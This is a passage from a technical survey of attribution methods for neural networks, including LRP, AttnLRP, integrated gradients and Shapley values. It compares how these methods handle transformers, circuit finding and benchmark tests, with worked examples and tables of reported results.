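Because of the factor z_i, the softmax rule changes when the same number is added to every logit, even though this leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged. Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and their values are 4 and 0. The output is then 2, and the attention weights receive relevances of 1 and 0. If both logits are 0, neither logit receives any relevance. If both are 5, they receive 2.5 and −2.5. AttnLRP can therefore violate implementation invariance at the softmax as well as in products of three factors.

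For normalization, AttnLRP uses the same rule as conservative propagation. Achtibat and colleagues derive it from a Taylor expansion at zero, but this derivation is weak because the slope of layer normalization there is 1/√ε, or 1,000 when ε = 10⁻⁶, while an input with a variance of 1 passes through almost unscaled. The rule gives sensible shares only because it discards or redistributes this error.

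Achtibat and colleagues tested the method by replacing tokens or image patches, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant. The table gives the area between the two resulting curves, so higher is better.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Llama 2, film reviews | Llama 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
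| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Conservative propagation with LRP-γ | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the image transformer, nearly all of the gain over conservative propagation came from using LRP-γ in the linear layers. The language models did not need LRP-γ, so the results for Llama 2 are better evidence for the new rules. The largest difference was in Mixtral 8x7b, which uses an extra softmax to route each token to specialised subnetworks. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage, the highest-scoring token lay in the correct answer 96 per cent of the time with AttnLRP and 50 per cent with conservative propagation. For Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention layers, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent.

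### Relevance for word order

Attention alone ignores the order of the tokens, so transformers need a positional encoding. Some models add a position vector to each embedding, while many newer ones rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out in *Revisiting LRP* (2025) that earlier rules assign no relevance to positional information. In models that add position vectors, leaving out the relevance of those vectors breaks conservation.

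Their remedy is to treat each input as a pair of a token and its position. If the model adds an embedding E and a position vector P, LRP-ε divides the relevance between them in proportion to their values. For a coordinate with E = 3, P = 1 and a relevance of 8, the embedding gets 6 and the position gets 2. If the model instead encodes position by rotating queries and keys, they apply AttnLRP's product rule to each rotated query and key, so the rotation receives half of the relevance. They record positional relevance separately for each layer, since the rotations occur in every layer.

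Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on text and images, and in some cases positional relevance alone outperformed existing methods. But they compute each token's score by adding up only its positive relevances. The final scores therefore generally don't conserve relevance, even though the propagation rules do, and no token can be scored as evidence against the prediction.

### The comparison with leave-one-out

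You et al. compared both sets of rules with leave-one-out. They fine-tuned BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on the two collections of film reviews, then masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the output for the predicted class. The table gives the average correlation between these changes and each method's scores. It also gives the result of a deletion test similar to that of Achtibat et al., where higher numbers are again better.

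| Method | SST, correlation | SST, deletion | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short texts, conservative propagation agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. therefore blamed AttnLRP's softmax rule for the gap and replaced it with the conservative rule in only some layers. The correlation with leave-one-out rose most when they changed the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in early ones.

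One suggested cause is that the softmax gives uniform weights even without any evidence, and LRP then spreads relevance evenly. AttnLRP's formula doesn't support this explanation, because logits of zero receive no relevance and equal logits receive relevances that add up to zero. A second suggested cause is more convincing. If the logits are large but similar, removing one token can change the attention weights drastically, and a linear approximation at the input cannot predict such a change.

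You and colleagues also included leave-one-out in their test of multiplication order on small networks without a softmax. The AttnLRP scores for the two orders correlated at 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both orders, but these correlated at −0.37 with leave-one-out. The researchers normalized each set of scores to sum to 1. If they divided by the plain sum, a negative sum would reverse every sign, which could account for some of the low and negative correlations.

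Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard for long texts. On IMDB, leave-one-out's deletion result was less than half of AttnLRP's. A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing any single word changes little. When AttnLRP disagrees with leave-one-out, it doesn't predict the effect of deleting single words, but it may still identify the words that matter together.

### Newer rules and tests

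*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends a vector for the predicted token back through the network, using AttnLRP's expansion for the softmax. Users choose how much relevance goes through the values and how much through the queries and keys, and they make a similar choice for the gates in the MLP. On a set of factual sentences, token scores were most accurate when the value side received 50 to 70 per cent of the relevance. This suggests a compromise between AttnLRP, which splits relevance equally, and conservative propagation, which sends all of it through the values.

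By default, the value side receives half. This setting makes the method closely resemble AttnLRP, but the main comparison on Llama-3.1-8B includes no version of LRP. In that comparison, the method beat integrated gradients on all three datasets, but averaging the attention weights came close on questions about a passage, scoring 72.4 against the method's 74.8.

The same paper measured how much relevance the softmax bias absorbs. The loss was about 2.3 per cent per layer, which, if constant, would compound over the model's 32 layers to leave less than half of the relevance. At the input, the normalized gap between the sum of the scores and the output was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input. A method that conserves the output would have a gap of 0.

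Other recent work tries to avoid deriving new rules for each model. *HiLRP* (2026) breaks attention mechanisms down into four kinds of operation:

- linear layers, which use LRP-ε or LRP-γ
- products, whose relevance it splits equally
- normalizing operations and gates, including the softmax, whose denominator or gate it treats as constant
- operations that need no rule

An attention mechanism built from these operations then conserves relevance without a new derivation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead runs LRP on the graph of operations that software already records to compute gradients.

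The choice between the two attention rules sometimes makes little difference. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied LRP to transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells. In one model, replacing AttnLRP with the conservative attention rule barely changed the ranking of genes. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.999 when the test masked genes in the same cells that had supplied the scores, and 0.946 when the ranking combined all cells. On every architecture, LRP gave the most faithful scores of the methods compared.

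Simulated data provide a more independent check, because the researchers know which inputs caused which outputs. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers to forecast simulated time series and averaged the absolute AttnLRP scores over many examples. The inputs with the highest averages matched the true causes about as well as, or better than, those identified by established methods for finding causes. This supports using the scores to find influential inputs, but it doesn't test their signs or whether they are right for a single prediction.

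In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) adjusted a model's keys and values while it answered questions about images, so that AttnLRP assigned more relevance to the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on questions about whether an object was present rose from 79.8 to 87.9 per cent. AttnLRP scores can therefore guide a useful change to a model, although the improvement doesn't prove that the scores were correct for the unchanged model.

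### Integrated gradients on embeddings

Tokens are discrete, so a model's output has no gradient with respect to them. For text, integrated gradients therefore uses the token embeddings as the input. The method moves every embedding coordinate from a baseline value to its actual value, computes a score for each coordinate and adds up each token's scores. Common baselines are a vector of zeros and the embedding of a padding token.

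The points on the path between the baseline and the input usually don't correspond to any word. For example, the vector halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and "excellent" never appeared in training, so the network's gradient there may be meaningless. Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed discretized integrated gradients in 2021 to reduce this problem. Their path goes through points close to the embeddings of real words, although these words can still form a text that nobody would write.

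Normalization causes a further problem with a zero baseline. Suppose a network normalizes the whole embedding before using it, and the embedding has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. At a fraction α of the way along the path, each normalized coordinate has reached α/√(α² + ε) of its final value. With ε = 10⁻⁶, this is 99.5 per cent at α = 0.01. Almost all the change in the output therefore happens in the first hundredth of the path, and a sum with 100 evenly spaced steps recovers only about 1 per cent of the change in the normalized coordinates. Checking whether the scores add up to the difference in output would reveal the error. This steepness may contribute to the poor results of integrated gradients on transformers, though the effect depends on the baseline and on where the network normalizes.

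### Scoring neurons and layers

Integrated gradients can also score a network's internal parts. Kedar Dhamdhere, Mukund Sundararajan and Qiqi Yan introduced conductance in 2018, which measures how much of the attribution flows through a hidden neuron h. As the input moves along the straight line, the neuron's conductance is

∫₀¹ ∂f/∂h · h′(α) dα

where h′(α) is the rate at which its activation changes. The conductances of all neurons in a layer add up to the change in output, provided no connection bypasses the layer.

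Conductance differs from applying integrated gradients directly to a hidden layer. In the earlier function ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) + x2 − 1), with input (3, 2) and baseline (0, 0), the inner neuron has a conductance of 1.8, and x2 accounts for the remaining 1.2 of the output. If we instead move the inner neuron and x2 in a straight line from 0 to their final values of 2, each receives 1.5. The results differ because this second path includes combinations of activations that no point on the line from the baseline to the input produces.

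*LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) uses this second approach within each layer of a transformer. Since a layer outputs vectors, the method first reduces each output to one number, its distance from the output at the baseline. It then computes how much each token contributes to each attention head and how much each head contributes to the layer's output, multiplies the two, and sums the products over the heads. If the decomposition is consistent, the result should match integrated gradients for the whole layer.

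Suzuki and colleagues tested whether two calculations with integrated gradients agree, using 1,700 sentences and BERT-base. The choice of baseline for attention affected the agreement far more than the choice for the MLP. The smallest average distance between the two results was 0.214, with the target token's own embedding as the baseline for both attention and the layer. Changing the MLP's baseline from zero to the attention output at the start of the path altered the distance by about 0.001 at most. Both calculations could still misrepresent the layer even if they agree, and Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that their straight paths may leave the range of realistic activations.

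LRP calculates relevance for every internal neuron as a by-product. Achtibat and colleagues used this to find a neuron in the language model Phi-1.5 that contributed to the prediction "Arctic" after "The ice bear lives in the". When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that they had linked to sweets, the model continued a similar prompt with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Amplifying the second neuron might have had this effect on its own, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the first neuron contributed.

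### Finding circuits

Researchers look for circuits in language models, which are small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. A common test uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its activation on an altered prompt and measures the change in output. This requires a separate run for each component, and a large model has thousands of attention heads and far more neurons.

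Attribution patching estimates all these changes from one gradient. If a component has the activation a on the original prompt and a′ on the altered one, the estimated change is

(a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a

This is the linear formula with the altered prompt as the baseline and the sign reversed. Like gradient × input, it misses the effect of saturated neurons.

Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In 2024, Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov applied the idea to the connections between components, called edges, and found circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour better than circuits found with a single gradient. The amount of computation grows with the number of points but not with the number of edges.

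Relevance patching keeps the single backward pass but replaces the ordinary gradient with LRP's modified gradient. *RelP* (2025) compared it with attribution patching on eight language models, using activation patching on 100 prompts as the standard. Relevance patching was more accurate, particularly for the outputs of MLPs and for the running sum to which every layer adds its output. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with activation patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. Relevance patching also found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, with less computation.

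A likely source of this improvement is the treatment of normalization, where the ordinary gradient discards almost all of the relevance. The improvement probably doesn't come from solving saturation, which LRP-0 doesn't do either.

Jantsch and colleagues compared their method with activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the task with the two names. The correlation was 0.80, and the methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, mainly because about 900 heads had almost no effect and their order was largely noise. On a dataset of questions about long passages, their method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371 seconds.

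Jantsch and colleagues also tested the rankings by removing the top components or keeping only those. On factual sentences, their method scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4. On the task with the two names, their method scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations, without any attribution, scored 92.9. They explain part of this shortfall by the fact that their method divides up the output for the correct name before the final softmax, so it misses components that raise the name's probability by suppressing the alternatives.

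## What measurements show about the three families

Nobody knows the true attribution for a trained network, so researchers rank attribution methods using substitutes for the correct scores. Without the true attribution, they also can't be sure whether a strange heatmap comes from the method or from the network. Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, note that researchers have not agreed that any of the substitutes is objective, and that different ones often lead to different conclusions. The choice of substitute matters because attribution methods disagree so much. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

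### How the tests work and where they fail

Deletion tests replace the highest-scoring features first and track how fast the output falls. Insertion tests start from a blank or blurred input, restore the highest-scoring features first, and track how fast the output rises. Both have the same weaknesses as removal-based methods, because they give the network inputs unlike those it was trained on and their results depend on the replacement value.

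Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores. For the two-input example at (3, 1), LRP-0 gives (3, −1), integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) and the z+ rule gives (1, 0). All three methods rank x1 first, and deleting x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so all three get the same result on a deletion test.

A measure called infidelity does use the sizes of the scores. It subtracts a random change I from the input and compares the actual drop in output with the drop that the scores R predict:

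E[(Σ I_i R_i − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

This formula suits sensitivities better than attributions. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3, the attribution against a zero baseline is 6. Lowering x by 1 lowers the output by 2, as the gradient predicts, but using the attribution in the formula predicts a drop of 6. A fair test of attributions requires expressing I as the fraction of each feature removed.

Remove-and-retrain tests avoid giving the network unfamiliar inputs by removing the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data. They then train a new network and measure how much accuracy drops. But the scores explain the original network, and the new one can learn to use other features that carry the same information. The test also takes a lot of computation, since a separate network must be trained for each combination of method and fraction of features removed.

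Localization tests compare the scores with an object that people have outlined. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object, and other localization tests measure what share of the scores falls there. A faithful method fails such a test if the network relies on the background.

In constructed tasks, researchers decide which inputs are relevant. For text, they can insert words that reveal the answer, confirm that the trained model uses them, and check whether a method ranks them near the top. This works well for a single such shortcut. When several inputs act together, researchers also have to define how much of the prediction to attribute to each, and the network may not have learned the intended rule.

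Passing a randomization test is only weak evidence for a method. Sarpong and Commey also cite evidence that measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with each other, so the method that scores best on one often scores worst on another.

### Early comparisons

Ancona and colleagues removed random sets of n features, for many values of n, and correlated the change in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Leave-one-out has a perfect correlation at n = 1 by definition, but its correlation fell as n grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did better on larger sets. All the methods gave nearly the same result on a shallow text classifier that behaved almost linearly.

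In 2022, Sukrut Rao, Moritz Böhle and Bernt Schiele used the grid test described earlier, in which only one cell of a grid of images can affect each class score. Integrated gradients always pass, because the derivatives of the score with respect to the other cells are zero. The test detects attributions to cells that can't affect the score, but it doesn't check whether the attributions within the right cell are correct.

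They also found that earlier comparisons had applied different methods at different layers. This gave Grad-CAM, which weights the activations of a late layer by their average gradients, an advantage over methods that score pixels. Integrated gradients located objects much better at a late layer than at the pixels, so some of the apparent differences between methods came from the choice of layer. Smoothing the scores also helped.

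### One image transformer, several winners

*Playing the Network Backward* compares members of all three families on the image transformer ViT-B/16, using 565 test images from 50 classes. The researchers tuned each method on separate images, choosing the settings that best located the objects. The main comparison doesn't include integrated gradients. In the table, the deletion score is the area under the curve of the model's output as the first 20 per cent of pixels are deleted, so lower is better.

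| Method | Share of scores on the object | Pointing game | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 |
| LRP-γ | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 |
| Routing game, tuned | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 |

A different method scores best in each column. KernelSHAP leads the pointing game but does worse than SmoothGrad on deletion. Part of its lead comes from dividing the picture into 80 patches and giving every pixel in a patch the same score, so it succeeds if any pixel of the highest-scoring patch lies on the object. When the researchers instead drew one pixel at random from that patch, KernelSHAP lost its lead.

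The tuned routing game, the paper's own adaptation of the αβ rule, puts the largest share of its scores on the object but is clearly worse than both LRP methods on deletion. This suggests that concentrating the scores on the object can leave out evidence that the network uses elsewhere in the picture. Choosing the game's settings for faithfulness instead improved its deletion score to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. The advantage of LRP rules on deletion also held for the convolutional networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

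### A watermark that may or may not matter

One of the best-known successes of attribution is the horse classifier that relied on a copyright tag. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether a highlighted tag is good evidence of such a shortcut. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three settings:

- a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, so that it helps to predict the class
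- the same watermark on half of each, so that it carries no information about the class
- no watermark in training

The networks from the first setting learned the shortcut. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. The networks from the second setting scored about 0.89 whichever pictures they were tested on.

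But every attribution method highlighted the watermark in all three settings, giving its area about twice the average score per pixel. Clark and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explained. The table compares the first two settings.

| Method | Explained by a watermark in the picture | Explained by whether it was informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
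| Gradient SHAP, similar to expected gradients | 68% | 2% |
| LRP-ε | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ rule | 67% | 3% |
| Pixel brightness, no network | 51% | 0% |
| Edge detector, no network | 39% | 0% |

The scores were consistently higher when the watermark was informative, but the difference was far too small to identify a shortcut in practice. Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding so that white was 0 and black was 1. The pictures looked the same and the newly trained networks were about as accurate, but the watermark now lowered the LRP-ε and Gradient SHAP scores of the area it covered. This is expected of methods that multiply by the pixel's value or its distance from a baseline.

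Clark and colleagues conclude that the scores mainly reflect conspicuous structure in the picture and are largely independent of the network. The claim of independence goes too far, because a network that has never seen a watermark may still react to one. The networks from the third setting were slightly less accurate on watermarked pictures. A high score can then correctly reflect the watermark's effect on the output. A network from the second setting may also use the watermark to work out what is underneath it. The researchers also took absolute values of the scores, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against the class. Still, the results undermine the usual inference that a network has learned a shortcut when the scores highlight a tag. Testing the network directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is more reliable.

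### How methods divide joint effects

A constructed task with several interacting inputs needs a rule for dividing their joint effect. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, write fourteen methods in one formula that makes this rule explicit. They expand the network around the baseline b, keeping the higher-order terms that a first-order expansion drops, and group the terms by the features they contain:

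f(x) = f(b) + Σ_i ψ(i) + Σ_S J(S)

The independent effect ψ(i) is the sum of the terms that contain only feature i. The joint effect J(S) is the sum of those that contain every feature in the set S and no others. An attribution is a weighted sum of these effects, and the methods differ in their weights.

One example is a classifier for study rooms with the output 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. With all three present, the output is 5. The book has an independent effect of 3, and the three objects have a joint effect of 2. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, so the book scores 3⅔ and the desk and the lamp ⅔ each. Leave-one-out gives the whole joint effect to each object, so they score 5, 2 and 2, which add up to 9.

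For f = x1·x2 with a zero baseline, the whole output is a joint effect of x1 and x2. At (2, 3) the output is 6. Integrated gradients gives x1 a score of 2 · ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3 and x2 also gets 3, which match the Shapley values. Gradient × input gives x1 a score of 2 · 3 = 6 and x2 a score of 3 · 2 = 6, so its scores sum to 12, twice the output.

The table extends the earlier comparison of integrated gradients and the Shapley value to leave-one-out and gradient × input, for a term that contains x_i to the power k_i. Gradient × input attributes k_i times the term to x_i, because x_i times the derivative of x_i^(k_i) is k_i·x_i^(k_i).

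| Method | What feature i receives from a term | x1·x2² at (1, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | k_i divided by the sum of the powers | (1/3, 2/3) | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 divided by the number of features | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |
| Leave-one-out | The whole term | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Gradient × input | k_i times the term | (1, 2) | 3 |

Deng, Zou and colleagues classify gradient × input differently, as a method that uses only each feature's first-order independent effect. But the function x1·x2 has no independent effects at a zero baseline, yet gradient × input still gives both features a score.

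They also propose three principles for a faithful method. It should cover nearly all the terms, give a feature no share of an effect it plays no part in, and distribute each effect exactly once. By their analysis, integrated gradients, expected gradients, the Shapley value, DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP satisfy all three. Gradient × input and LRP-ε fail the first because they leave out higher-order terms. The αβ rule and deep Taylor decomposition fail the second because they can give an input with a positive contribution part of a joint effect among inputs with negative contributions. Leave-one-out fails the third.

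For backward-propagation methods, the theorems cover only one layer at a time, so they don't guarantee that DeepLIFT divides effects properly in a deep network. The framework also covers ReLU networks only through smooth approximations. The principles don't establish whether integrated gradients or the Shapley value is better. Deng, Zou and colleagues suggest that the Shapley value may suit images better, because integrated gradients give brighter pixels a larger share of a joint effect. Their own formula doesn't support this, since the shares depend on the features' exponents, not their values. For example, both features of x1·x2 score 5 at (10, 1).

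### Tables of data with a known rule

How methods divide joint effects among inputs can determine their ranking on a benchmark. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, trained small ReLU networks on three synthetic tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. The correct scores came from the rule that generated the data, and the first three columns below give each method's rank correlation with them. The last two columns give results from remove-and-retrain tests on real data about incomes and credit card defaults, and lower is better in these two columns.

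| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient × input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |

AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, is gradient × input with a filter that keeps only the directions in which gradients are large across the training data. It came first on every synthetic task and last on the income data, where integrated gradients did best. On the credit data, LIME came first and integrated gradients fourth. The differences on real data are at most 0.01, so these reversals mainly show that the retraining test barely separated the methods.

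One weakness of the synthetic results is that Katakam computed the correct scores for the nonlinear tasks by applying gradient × input to the true rule. For example, one class in the interaction task has the score x1·x2 + x3. At (1, 1, 0.8), gradient × input gives (1, 1, 0.8) and ranks x3 last, while integrated gradients and the Shapley value give (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) and rank it first. Both would therefore fail the test even on a network that had learned the rule perfectly.

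The networks had also not learned the rules perfectly. Katakam had added noise that made some training labels wrong, yet the networks for the nonlinear tasks fitted all of them, probably by using irrelevant features to memorise some examples. In the sparse task, integrated gradients gave 45 per cent of the total score to irrelevant features. The benchmark counts this as an error, but some of it may accurately describe the network.

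### The Lorenz-63 test

Higgs and colleagues built a separate reference for each kind of method from known physics. The Lorenz-63 system describes a simplified fluid by three numbers that change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x), dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y, dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Its state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Near the crossing, a tiny change in the state can determine which lobe it circles next. The network receives the current state and predicts the state 0.25 time units later.

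The equations also determine how much a small change in each input changes each later value. From these true derivatives, the researchers constructed three references:

- the derivatives themselves, for comparison with the network's gradient
- each derivative times the input's value, for gradient × input and LRP
- the derivatives averaged along the line from the mean state and multiplied by the distance from it, for integrated gradients and the Shapley value

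Seven methods were compared with each other and with all three references at 500 states. The methods formed three groups, and each reference correlated most with the group it was meant for. Gradient × input had a correlation of 0.95 with LRP-ε and LRP-γ, but only 0.68 with LRP when one layer used the αβ rule with α = 1 and β = 0. The plain gradient's correlations with gradient × input and the LRP rules were close to zero, ranging from −0.08 to 0.02.

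Comparing a method with the wrong reference reduced agreement on the sizes of the scores more than agreement on their signs. The signs agreed in 90 to 100 per cent of cases with the matching reference and in 65 to 76 per cent with another. The correlation between the sizes was 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, except for the αβ rule, and 0.19 to 0.33 with another. A benchmark with a single reference can therefore rank a method low because the method measures something different from what the reference measures.

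The references are calculated by applying each method's formula to the true equations, so good agreement shows that the network has learned the right derivatives. It doesn't show that the formula divides credit well. For the plain gradient, any disagreement must come from the network, because the gradient is exactly the network's derivative.

This makes the test informative about the network. For six of the seven methods, the scores matched their reference better where the system stretches small disturbances much more in one direction than in others, as it does near the crossing. Forecasts were worse there. In the calm lobes, errors hardly grow, so a network can have the wrong derivatives and still forecast well. The measure may explain part of this pattern. It compares only the directions of the two sets of scores, and an error of a given size changes the direction less where the true derivatives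 are large.

The test is possible only because the system is small and its equations are known. Higgs and colleagues also warn against applying standard tests to weather models. Deleting one variable can break its physical balance with the others, and near a tipping point a small change in the input should sometimes change the explanation a lot.

### Computing cost

The families differ more clearly in how much computation they need than in accuracy. The table gives the number of network evaluations per explanation, and timings from *Playing the Network Backward* for one image on ViT-B/16 and from Katakam for one synthetic dataset with 1,000 test examples.

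| Method | Evaluations per explanation | Seconds per image | Seconds per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient × input | 1 backward pass | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LRP-γ; AttnLRP | 1 backward pass | 0.08; 0.10 | not tested |
| SmoothGrad | 50 backward passes | 1.12 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 50 backward passes | not given | 1.97 |
| LIME | 1,000 runs | not given | about 15 |
| Deep SHAP | 200 comparison examples | not tested | about 33 |
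| KernelSHAP | 2,208 runs | 6.71 | not tested |
| Exact Shapley value, d features | 2^d runs | not feasible | not tested |

On the image transformer, KernelSHAP took about 70 times as long as AttnLRP, even though it scored only 80 patches rather than all 50,176 pixels. Exact Shapley values for 80 patches would take 2⁸⁰ runs, or about 10²⁴. Deep SHAP's running time grows with the number of comparison examples, so it can take longer than integrated gradients even though it needs no path.

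For a linear model, the methods need about the same amount of computation. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses exact Shapley values for a linear classifier with 32,768 input features. Like integrated gradients, these values reduce to the linear formula, with each feature's average as its baseline, so they can be computed without evaluating subsets of features. For a small nonlinear network, the study approximates the Shapley values with Deep SHAP, and only for the 116 active features.
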